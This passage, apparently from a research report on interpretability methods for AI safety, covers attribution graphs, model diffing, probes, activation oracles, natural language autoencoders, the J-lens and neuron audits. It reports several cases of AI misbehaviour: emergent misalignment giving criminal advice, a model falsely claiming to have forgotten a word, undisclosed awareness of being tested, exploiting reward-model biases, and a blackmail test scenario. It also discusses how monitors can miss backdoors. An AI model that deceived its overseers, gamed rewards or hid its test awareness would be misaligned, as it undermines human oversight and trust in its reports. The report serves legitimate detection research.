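Here ℓ is the model's score for a token, and the gradient ∇ measures how much the gap changes with a small change in the activation **x**. If a feature has a strength of 4 and moving one unit in its direction widens the gap by 0.5, its attribution is 4 × 0.5 = 2.

The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and Bryant's team, the Lakers. Looking at the most active features would not have revealed this chain, because the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activity and the California feature 97th. Of the ten features with the largest effects under ablation, eight were among the top ten by attribution but only three were among the ten most active. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the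 important features mostly reflected the input or the output, probably because the intermediate steps took place in layers the researchers hadn't mapped.

Attribution graphs extend this to every layer. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which transcoders replace the model's MLPs. The researcher runs one prompt, records how attention and the other non-linear steps behaved, and holds them fixed. Near that prompt, the whole model is then linear, and the contribution of an earlier feature *s* to a later feature *t* is

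$$A_{s \to t} = f_s \, \mathbf{d}_s^{\top} J_{s \to t} \, \mathbf{w}_t$$

where **d**ₛ is the direction that *s* adds, **w**ₜ is the direction that *t* detects, and *J* describes how a change at the first place reaches the second. These contributions add up to the later feature's input, apart from fixed terms such as its bias. Each active feature, input token and possible output becomes a node in the graph, and each contribution becomes an edge.

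Transcoders don't reproduce an MLP's output perfectly, so the graph also needs nodes for the reconstruction error. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features in an image generator, includes such nodes. If a large part of an answer comes from error nodes, the researcher at least knows that the labelled features don't account for that part.

A full graph is too large to read, so researchers prune it. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) kept the features that together accounted for 80% of the effect on the output, and the edges that accounted for 95% of the edge effect. If five features contributed 40%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, this rule would keep the first three. The other two might be essential on a different prompt, but a safety team that labelled only the features in the pruned graph would not know what they represent.

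Even a pruned graph may be hard to understand. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that their graphs gave them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs leave gaps partly because they hold attention fixed, so they can show that information moved from one token to another but not why. Reading a graph also takes skilled work, since researchers usually have to group related nodes by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates some of this grouping but does not explain attention.

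A more recent method, from Chen, He and Mesgarani's *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), chooses features before labelling them. They tested two small models on tasks such as completing "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For each prompt, they kept the features with the largest estimated effects and measured how closely the reduced model's predictions matched the original's. Keeping 100 features chosen this way matched the original predictions about as well as keeping 4,000 active features chosen at random.

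This 40-fold saving is real, but the match was poor. On the task with names, 100 features recovered only 34% of one model's preference for the right name and 39% of the other's, and 200 features recovered 43% and 55%. The limit of 100 also applies to each prompt separately, so researchers studying many prompts would have to label every feature that appears in any of them.

Chen and colleagues found that ranking features one at a time missed some that mattered mainly in combination. They measured the synergy of two features as their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. For example, if two features recover 2% and 3% of a behaviour alone but 15% together, their synergy is 10 percentage points. One feature in Llama-3.2-1B responded to words beginning with "J" and ranked just below the cutoff. It had positive synergy with a later feature for given names, apparently because it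 helped the model recognise names like Jacob. Fifty features chosen with synergy taken into account did about as well as 75 chosen without it, which leaves a third fewer features to label for each prompt.

### Features that change between two models

Safety teams often want to know how a round of training changed a model. In model diffing, they run the same prompts through the model before and after the training and compare how active each feature is. They then need to label only the features whose activity changed.

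The leading example concerns emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect at OpenAI by training GPT-4o on bad advice. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a version trained only on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

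To find out why, the OpenAI researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from its pretraining. They ran the original and misaligned models on 44 prompts that could bring out the bad behaviour, and calculated how much each feature's average activity changed. They kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases for the next step.

An increase could be a side effect, so the researchers tested each of these features by steering, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the model's activations. They looked for features that made the original model misaligned when added and made the misaligned models behave better when subtracted. They ended up with ten, and only then studied closely what they meant.

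The most effective feature was a "toxic persona" feature, most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Several others concerned sarcasm or satire, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to represent such characters during pretraining. Because these characters would give bad advice, fine-tuning on it made their features more active, and the model took on their other behaviour too.

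The ten features ranked 10th, 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd by increase in activity. None of the nine features that increased the most was among them, and a team that tested only the first 100 would have missed six. The size of the increase is therefore useful for making a long list of candidates but poor for choosing among them. The search stopped at 1,000, so there may be more such features further down.

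The toxic persona feature helped detect misalignment as well as explain it. Among the models studied, the change in the feature's activity perfectly separated misaligned models from the others. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the standard test found no misalignment at that level. That test first detected misalignment at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. This is good evidence that a feature can provide an early warning, at least for a problem that researchers have already studied.

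Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively straightforward. They knew about the behaviour beforehand, had prompts that produced it and could grade it automatically. The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so the misalignment was probably one of the largest changes. They partly tested what would happen without this knowledge by comparing feature activity on the fine-tuning data alone. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that increased the most. However, the steering step needed a known behaviour to measure, and the researchers don't know how well it would work without one.

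Another difficulty is that training on car advice also makes features about cars more active. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) addresses this by comparing the misaligned model with one trained on harmless examples from the same subject. If the activation of a feature for engines rises by 3 units in one model and by 2.9 in the other, the difference is only 0.1, so the feature drops off the list. The comparison needs a harmless dataset that closely resembles the harmful one. Such a dataset is easy to get for bad advice written to order, but harder to get for the mixed data used to train a commercial model.

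A dictionary trained on the earlier model can't show features that later training adds, but emergent misalignment seems to involve directions that were already there. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports extracting the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues suggest that after longer training, a crosscoder trained on both models may be necessary, which would bring back part of the training cost.

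### Features outside the selection

Features with similar directions don't always do the same job. The directions in a neighbourhood come from the decoder, so they describe what each feature adds to an activation, not when it becomes active. The neighbourhood around immunology included legal immunity, which has little to do with disease. A monitor for dangerous biology that treated every neighbour as a warning sign would raise false alarms on text about diplomatic immunity.

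The opposite mistake is more serious for a safety team. Features that contribute to the same behaviour can have quite different meanings, so a search around one of them may miss the others. When Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to forget a word, it claimed to have done so, although it can't. They noticed that a feature for inner conflict was active just before the answer. Raising that feature to twice its maximum made Sonnet reveal the word and admit that it couldn't forget. They had found the feature by checking which features were active, not by searching near a deception feature. They described its neighbourhood in terms of trade-offs, opposing principles, reluctance and guilt, and didn't mention lying. The sarcasm features in GPT-4o are a similar case, since few people looking for the cause of malicious advice would have started with satire.

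Attribution and diffing can find unlabelled features only if they are active on the prompts tested. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found evidence that redundant features involved in refusals can stay inactive until something suppresses the others. An inactive feature has an attribution of zero, so it does not appear in the attribution graph, and diffing shows no change in a feature that is inactive in both models. If a developer removed the labelled features for a harmful behaviour, an unlabelled backup feature could therefore become active and produce the same behaviour.

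Redundant features can be hard to detect even when they are active. When Chen and colleagues removed features one at a time, most removals had no effect because other features compensated. On average, only 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had a measurable effect. A search by direction might find some backups if they point in a similar direction to the features they replace, since it doesn't require them to be active. It would make sense to take the features with the largest effects, add their neighbours by direction, and then repeat the experiment with the first group suppressed to see which other features become active.

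A developer could also label a random sample of the features outside the selection to estimate how many relevant ones it had missed. This takes little work, but it can't rule out a large number of missed features. If none of 10,000 randomly chosen features were relevant, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of the rest were. In a dictionary of 34 million, that could still be 10,000 features, as many as the developer had originally selected.

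## Reading activations without building a dictionary

Developers can also study activations without a dictionary. If they know what they are looking for, they can train a small classifier to detect it. Otherwise, they can calculate which words an activation makes the model more likely to output, or have a language model describe the activation in words. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers moved toward simpler tools like these in 2025, after SAEs did worse than hoped on practical tasks.

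### Probes

The simplest of these tools is the linear probe. Given an activation **x**, it computes the probability that a concept is present as

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training sets the weights **w** and bias *b* using labelled examples, some with the concept and some without. In the earlier example with **x** = (3, 4, 2), a probe for French might have the weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a bias of −3. The score is 5 − 3 = 2, which σ turns into a probability of 88%. Deleting the French feature from the dictionary left French unlabelled, but the probe would still detect French because it uses the activation directly.

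A probe needs one weight for each number in the activation, plus a bias, so it has 10,001 parameters in the invented frontier model. Collecting activations for 5,000 training prompts of 200 tokens each takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the model. Running a thousand probes at every layer would add only about 1% to the compute needed to run the model. Most of the work is collecting labelled examples, which someone has to do separately for each concept.

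### Google DeepMind's comparison

Smith and colleagues chose a task on which they expected SAEs to have an advantage. They thought a classifier using only a few SAE features would be less likely than a probe using every number in the activation to learn accidental patterns in its training data, and would therefore do better on unfamiliar prompts.

They trained both kinds of classifier on 4,046 examples to recognise harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, and some harmful-looking ones were harmless because the user only asked how many words the text contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless rewordings that weren't in the training set.

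On a scale where 1 is perfect, the linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A classifier using about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

Smith and colleagues also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the score by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the reconstruction error contained some information about harmful intent. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, or the SAE may have failed to learn it. The researchers couldn't tell which, but a developer who only needs a detector can use the probe trained on the original activations either way.

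The researchers used the SAE's features to discover that the harmful training prompts were all instructions, while the harmless ones included questions. They removed differences like this before training either classifier, so the probe's near-perfect score partly depends on work done with the SAE.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful* (2025), by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, tested many more datasets, including cases with few training examples, very uneven classes, wrong labels or test data unlike the training data. SAE classifiers performed best on some datasets, but adding them to other methods did not consistently improve the results. According to Smith and colleagues, the SAE classifiers had an advantage only when many labels were wrong and perhaps when data were scarce.

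In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers say they were misled several times by promising SAE results that disappeared once they found a stronger method to compare against. The SAE also helped in cleaning data, but a simpler method, reading the passages on which an ordinary probe scored highest, revealed similar accidental patterns.

Anthropic's biology classifiers seem to be an exception, since SAE features beat raw activations on translated and encoded prompts. Part of that advantage may come from using each feature's highest activation in the prompt, which helps when evidence is spread over many tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this method didn't consistently beat probes that learn which tokens to attend to.

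### The pragmatic programme and its critics

Smith and colleagues deprioritised fundamental SAE research because of these results and other groups' disappointing attempts to use SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds to this evidence, reporting that three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features in artificial data, even though they explained about 71% of the variance.

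The DeepMind team described a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team had dropped complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal. It now picks a measurable task connected to a safety problem, tries the simplest methods first, and develops complicated ones only if those fail. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had told Wiblin in an 80,000 Hours interview that the most ambitious vision of the field was probably dead.

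The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers built a steering vector for test awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%. SAE features did not work better than this vector, despite years of research on them.

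The DeepMind team still values SAEs for finding things nobody was looking for, such as a model's internal signals for whether it can recall facts about a person or place. It advises switching to a purpose-built dataset once researchers have a specific concept to study.

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected to treating the classifier results as a test of whether dictionaries are complete, because even an SAE that decomposed every activation perfectly might not produce more robust classifiers. This seems right, since a probe on the raw activations can use any information that such an SAE would. But his objection doesn't explain why probes did worse on the reconstructions, which is more direct evidence that the dictionary was missing something.

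Marks also doubts that the main purpose of interpretability is to discover unexpected problems, which he puts at perhaps 35% of the expected value. He thinks more of the value lies in cases where no available data can separate the thing of interest from something else. The earlier classifier for professors and nurses is an example, because a researcher could remove gender from it by reading the feature labels, but not by training a probe on the same data. But deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, which Marks concedes made the task less convincing.

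Other critics object to judging interpretability by such tasks at all. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that this favours methods that score well over methods that explain how a model works. If understanding takes longer to become useful, DeepMind's approach could lead researchers to abandon a useful method too early. That is a reasonable case for continuing some SAE research, but it doesn't help a developer who has to choose a monitor now.

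### Small dictionaries built from known concepts

If researchers know all the concepts that matter for a task, they can calculate a feature for each one directly. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) did this in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* for sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, where the model has to predict who receives the drink.

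They described every sentence with three attributes, namely the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two appears first. The feature for an attribute *A* having the value *v* is

$$\mathbf{u}_{A=v} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x} \mid A=v] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}]$$

The feature for a value is the average activation over sentences with that value minus the average over all sentences. If the overall average is (1, 2) and the average for sentences that should end in "Mary" is (3, 2), then the Mary feature is (2, 0). Adding the three relevant features to the overall average approximates a sentence's activation.

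In GPT-2 small, these approximations preserved enough information for the model to do the task. Swapping one feature for another also let the researchers change a single attribute, such as which name came first. Some SAEs trained on the task's own sentences allowed edits about as precise, but the supervised dictionary is simpler to build because it only requires averages.

This method also requires a lot of prior knowledge about the task. Makelov and colleagues call the choice of attributes crucial, and they took theirs from an earlier study that had worked out how GPT-2 small does the task. The effort grows with the number of attributes and the complexity of the task. Nobody has a comparable list of attributes for how a model would hide its aims.

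### Models that describe activations

Probes and supervised dictionaries can only detect concepts that someone has chosen beforehand. An activation oracle is more flexible. It is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as whether a user seems to be a doctor. To make training data, researchers instruct a model to discuss a topic such as quantum mechanics, collect activations from later in the conversation, and write questions that they can answer from the instruction. Karvonen and colleagues, who named these models, found that it helps to train them on general text first. In one version of this training, the oracle learns to reproduce up to 50 tokens that came before the activation.

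In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 and found them unreliable. Simple rewordings of a question moved scores by up to 10% in either direction. Asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers used a simple training recipe, so better oracles may be possible. They gave no training cost, but said training on preceding tokens takes less compute than their own method.

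That method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), doesn't need a question. Like an SAE, it compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed version is a passage of text. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives the activation in place of a token in its prompt and writes a description. Another copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises

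$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - R(z)\|^2, \qquad z \sim V(\mathbf{x})$$

where *V* is the verbalizer, *R* is the reconstructor and *z* is the description.

To start training, Claude Opus 4.5 reads a piece of text and summarizes what a model might be thinking at the end of it. The verbalizer learns to write this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this step, the reconstructions explain 30 to 40% of the variance. The verbalizer then writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely, while the reconstructor trains on those descriptions. The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80% of the variance, roughly the same range as SAEs.

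The loss does not require the text to be truthful, or even readable. Without the summaries, some early runs produced garbled text while their reconstructions improved. In the final versions, paraphrasing a description, reordering it or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to use the ordinary meaning of the words rather than a hidden code.

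The only detailed training figures are for Gemma-3-27B, an open model. The reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,150 at the earlier price of $2 per GPU-hour. These figures don't include learning from the summaries. If compute grows in proportion to parameter count, an NLA for one layer of the invented frontier model would take about 3 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.03% of that model's training compute.

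An NLA takes far more compute to run than a probe. It generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens would produce five million tokens of description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to read in full. They usually have to choose which tokens to examine, and might choose the wrong ones.

### Test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to check Opus 4.6 before its release. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and never mentioned that the situation might be a test. But one NLA description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

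To measure this more systematically, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and had a language model check the descriptions for signs of test awareness. They flagged a transcript if any of its 50 descriptions showed such signs. Among ordinary coding conversations, they flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model's responses never mentioned suspecting a test.

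The 5% threshold is easy to reach, because one mistaken description is enough to flag a transcript. If one description in a thousand were wrong, and the mistakes were independent, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. The best evidence therefore comes from two experiments that changed how aware the model was likely to be. Steering the model toward test awareness increased the measured rate on all six evaluations tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though some differences were small enough to be noise.

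These results make it likely that the descriptions reflect some real awareness that the model doesn't mention. They don't show how often the model is aware, and the method can miss obvious cases. On the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than a simple check for written suspicions. This was partly because the 50 randomly sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage, but even descriptions of tokens right next to a written suspicion didn't mention it.

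### How far to trust a description

NLA descriptions often include false details. Anthropic's researchers had a model check the descriptions' claims about the text. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, claims about general topics were right about 64% of the time, but specific ones such as quotes and numbers were right only 24% of the time. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records named a historical source that the text didn't mention.

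Claims that appeared at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. On average, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims. All these checks concern claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the text. A claim that the model is planning to deceive someone can't be checked this way, so nobody knows whether such claims are right more or less often than claims about the input.

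Researchers can sometimes also confirm a description by checking the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned a Russian-speaking user long before the reply began. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples with a translated prompt and an untranslated answer. It would have been hard to think of the right question to ask an oracle in this case.

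In another test, a coding tool returned 492 for an arithmetic problem whose correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had calculated 491 beforehand. An attribution graph built from SAE features supported this, so a dictionary was still useful for checking the explanation.

The hardest test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had secretly trained to exploit the biases of reward models. Its training data included invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 such biases. The Decoder reports that automated investigators with an NLA but no access to the training data found this root cause in 12% of runs. Investigators that could only talk to the model or use an SAE almost never found it. The SAE, which was trained on general data, had a feature for one of the biases, putting chocolate in recipes, but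 no feature for the idea of reward-model bias.

This is strong evidence that an NLA can find something a general dictionary misses, though the NLA failed in 88% of runs. It's weaker evidence about what was in the activations, because the NLA started as a copy of the altered model and the verbalizer may have added what it had already learned about the Oxford study to the description. An investigator might not care where the clue came from, but a developer monitoring what is in the model's activations at a particular moment would. Depth also mattered, since descriptions from an NLA just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, while those from one two-thirds of the way through did not.

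### A shared space of words the model could say

In July 2026, Anthropic published a way to find readable directions without training a dictionary or a describer. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change in an activation affects what the model is likely to say, now or later in the text. The effect differs from one context to another, so they average it over many contexts:

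$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{x}_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial \mathbf{x}_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Here **x** is the activation under study, at layer *ℓ* and token *t*, and the final-layer activation at token *t′* determines the model's next word. Multiplying an activation by *J*ₗ estimates its usual effect on the final layer. The model's output weights then convert the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The researchers call this the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It needs only 1,000 prompts and one matrix per layer, and its directions are already labeled because each corresponds to a token.

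When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, it wrote only the numbers, but the lens also gave high scores to "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness". Only a few of the lens's directions are strongly active at once, so the researchers define the J-space as all the activations that combine a small number of these directions. They compare it to the global workspace, which a theory in neuroscience describes as the small part of the brain's information that is available for speech and deliberate reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), and some of their questions led Anthropic to revise its report.

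Reading only this space could be a principled shortcut for safety work. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but did poorly at complex internal reasoning. If a model needs such reasoning to plan a deception, at least some of the steps should appear in the J-space. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared there during safety tests, and removing the directions for those words sometimes exposed harmful behaviour. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

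But the shortcut leaves out most of the model's features, including those for much of its automatic processing. A model may not need deliberate reasoning for a harmful behaviour it has produced often enough in training. The tests on models with known misbehaviour are encouraging, but they don't show how often the method would reveal unknown misbehaviour. Averaging over ordinary text might also hide a concept that the model expresses only in rare situations, such as after a secret trigger. The results are also mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers.

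Another gap comes from using single tokens. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, give the example of a question about the boundary of a black hole, where the black hole is described but not named. The J-lens can show "black", but that could also be part of "black coffee". Their extension, Concept Lens, uses the model to generate complete phrases that begin with such tokens, then compares each phrase's representation with the activation.

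On 2,400 problems with an unstated intermediate concept, the correct phrase was among the top ten results 37% of the time, averaged over five open models. Using a different underlying lens raised this to 55%. The main difficulty was getting the correct phrase into the list of candidates. When the researchers added it themselves, it reached the top ten in 80 to 99% of cases. The extension therefore works much better for confirming a suspected concept than for discovering one.

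### What each tool costs

The table compares the tools on the invented frontier model, which takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations to process a token. The NLA estimate extrapolates from Gemma, and the lens estimate assumes prompts of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000. All figures are for one layer, except the lens's one-time compute, which covers every layer.

| Tool | One-time operations | Operations per token read | Can it reveal a concept nobody asked about? |
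|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 2 × 10¹⁷ per concept, plus labelled examples | 2 × 10⁴ | No |
| Activation oracle | Not disclosed | About 10¹³ for a 50-token answer | Only if a question happens to lead to it |
| NLA | 3 × 10²¹, plus learning from summaries | 10¹⁴ | Yes, if the verbalizer can put it into words |
| J-lens | 2 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10⁹ | Yes, if a single token expresses it |
| SAE with 34 million features | 7.5 × 10²², including labels | 7 × 10¹¹ | Yes, if the dictionary has a feature for it |

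A probe needs by far the least compute for any concept with good labelled examples. The case against building a dictionary is weaker when the concept is unknown. With all the reductions described earlier, training and labelling the SAE would take about 4 × 10²¹ operations, close to the estimate for an NLA. The SAE would also need less than a hundredth as many operations as the NLA to read each token, and its features are easier to trace to a particular part of the activation.

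The tools also work well together. A team could use the J-lens to scan a large number of transcripts, run an NLA on the few that look suspicious, and test its suspicions with a separate experiment. It could then train a probe on collected examples to monitor every conversation. This would probably catch many problems without a feature map, but finding nothing wouldn't support a claim that a problem is absent. For example, a model with an implanted backdoor may be unable to describe the trigger in words, so a tool that depends on that ability could miss it.

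## Explaining the network's own neurons and weights instead

Developers could also label the parts a network already has, such as its neurons. Anyone with a model's weights can count its neurons, and there are far fewer of them than a full dictionary would have features. Most researchers gave up on labelling neurons because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One, for example, is active on both academic citations and Korean text. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the field had misread this evidence.

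Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, earlier helped persuade other researchers that neurons were hard to read. He now thinks a whole network may be easier to understand than the parts people care about most, which would weaken the case for targeted maps. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known mixed neuron is in InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image-recognition model. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* describes it as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Cammarata and his colleagues presented it in 2020 as mixing unrelated concepts, and superposition became the leading explanation for such mixing. If superposition is the cause, which concepts share a neuron is close to arbitrary, and researchers have to separate them before they can study the network.

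Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes, such as the pointed face of a cat or the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train also activate it, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that a dobermann's face does not activate it. These cases matter because a description is more convincing when it also fits images that played no part in forming it.

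On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that both share the V shape. This is a weaker claim than saying that the neuron detects only V shapes. It also isn't obvious how a V shape would account for the cat legs.

A clever enough observer can find something in common among almost any set of things. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay sympathetic to Cammarata, imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, and suggests that the link is Italy, which produces all of them. The example is meant to show that people can overlook a neuron's sensible function, but it also shows how easily someone could invent one.

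Cammarata explains most mixed neurons by recursive generalization, in which a neuron first learns one pattern, then related patterns, then patterns related to those as training continues. One language-model neuron began by detecting "iy", then detected "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the combination was arbitrary. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 and followed the least legible neurons he could find, they came to respond to neighbouring subjects rather than unrelated ones.

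His other evidence comes from changing the architecture. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable at first. After later improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data, he found 99 to 100% of them easy to interpret. He also trained networks across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small networks had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for particular cars. If a shortage of neurons made unrelated concepts share them, this sharing should have been most common in the smallest networks, so the result is good evidence that superposition didn't cause the uninterpretable neurons in that model.

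A dictionary could still add something. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the early layers of the original model and split some of its polysemantic neurons into cleaner features.

### Why a whole network might be easier than a part

Cammarata compares interpretability to a crossword, where each answer restricts the ones that cross it. Suppose a neuron is active on the word "court", which could be about law or tennis. If neurons for judges and appeals feed into it, and its output makes the word "verdict" more likely, it is probably about law. A researcher looking at that neuron alone would have to guess. As more neurons are labelled, the rest should become easier to label, and he thinks larger models help further because their neurons are more specific and easier to recognise.

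He also doubts that researchers can pick out the important neurons beforehand. He thinks "deception" is a useful starting point, but the components that contribute to deceptive behaviour probably have a finer structure that researchers can discover only by looking inside the network. Evidence from dictionaries partly supports him, since a search centred on deception could easily have missed both the inner-conflict feature in Claude 3 Sonnet and the sarcasm features in GPT-4o.

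The crossword argument depends on most of the neighbouring labels being right. A person solving a crossword eventually notices a wrong answer because the letters don't fit, but labels constrain each other much less than letters do. If one language model writes all the labels and consistently misses the same kind of meaning, its mistakes may fit together well.

Not every safety question requires this much understanding. Google DeepMind's probe for harmful prompts was nearly perfect without any labelled neurons. Cammarata's argument is strongest when nobody knows which concept to look for, or when what seemed to be one concept turns out to be several.

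### How many labels a network needs

In many current models, a neuron multiplies two numbers together. For an input **x**, its activation is

$$a = \text{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x}), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where **g** and **u** are lists of weights. The first factor, called the gate, is large when **g** · **x** is large and close to zero when it is very negative. The second can have either sign. If **g** · **x** is 4, the gate is about 3.9, so the activation is about 7.9 when **u** · **x** is 2 and about −7.9 when it is −2. The neuron adds its output direction to the residual stream in the first case and subtracts it in the second. These two sides are the neuron's poles, and each can have its own meaning.

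Qwen3-32B, the open model that Cammarata audited, has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each. At two poles per neuron, that makes about 3.3 million poles. The invented frontier model could have about 25,000 neurons in each of its 100 layers, for 5 million poles. The table uses the earlier price of 0.14 cents per label.

| | Qwen3-32B, neurons | Frontier model, neurons | Frontier model, 34 million features per layer |
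|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 3.3 million | 5 million | 3.4 billion |
| Price of labelling | $4,600 | $7,000 | $4.8 million |
| Operations to train dictionaries | None | None | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |

Labelling every pole in the frontier model would take about 5 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.06% of the compute used to train it. This estimate assumes that a labelling model only reads some passages. If agents ran experiments on every pole and used 100 times as much compute, labelling would cost about $700,000. A mixture-of-experts model with ten times as many neurons in total would need ten times as many labels. Even so, a complete list of neuron labels is well within a frontier developer's budget, unlike a dictionary with a billion features per layer.

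The known total also makes gaps easier to find. A neuron without a good description is still on the list of neurons, so a developer can count such neurons and return to them later. When a dictionary has no feature for a concept, nothing in the dictionary marks the gap.

### What the Qwen audit measured

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. They did not yet understand the other 2 to 4%. Across the whole model, that would be about 2.9 million poles with one main job, 230,000 with two, and between 66,000 and 131,000 unexplained.

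Cammarata warns against relying on the exact percentages because they depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before the researchers ignore it. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, is weakly active on stories about other voyages and on steam engines. Some apparent second jobs came from faults in the tools. The Titanic neuron often detected that the word "boat" was about to come next, which a tool that looked only at earlier text had missed. When he examined strong activations more closely, about 97% of the neurons in his small samples were not arbitrary mixtures. He included an overall score partly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

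The figure looks like a large improvement on 2023, when Cammarata's automated labelling project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. That project studied GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. Cammarata has since returned to it with newer tools and, according to Hindustan Times, now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning.

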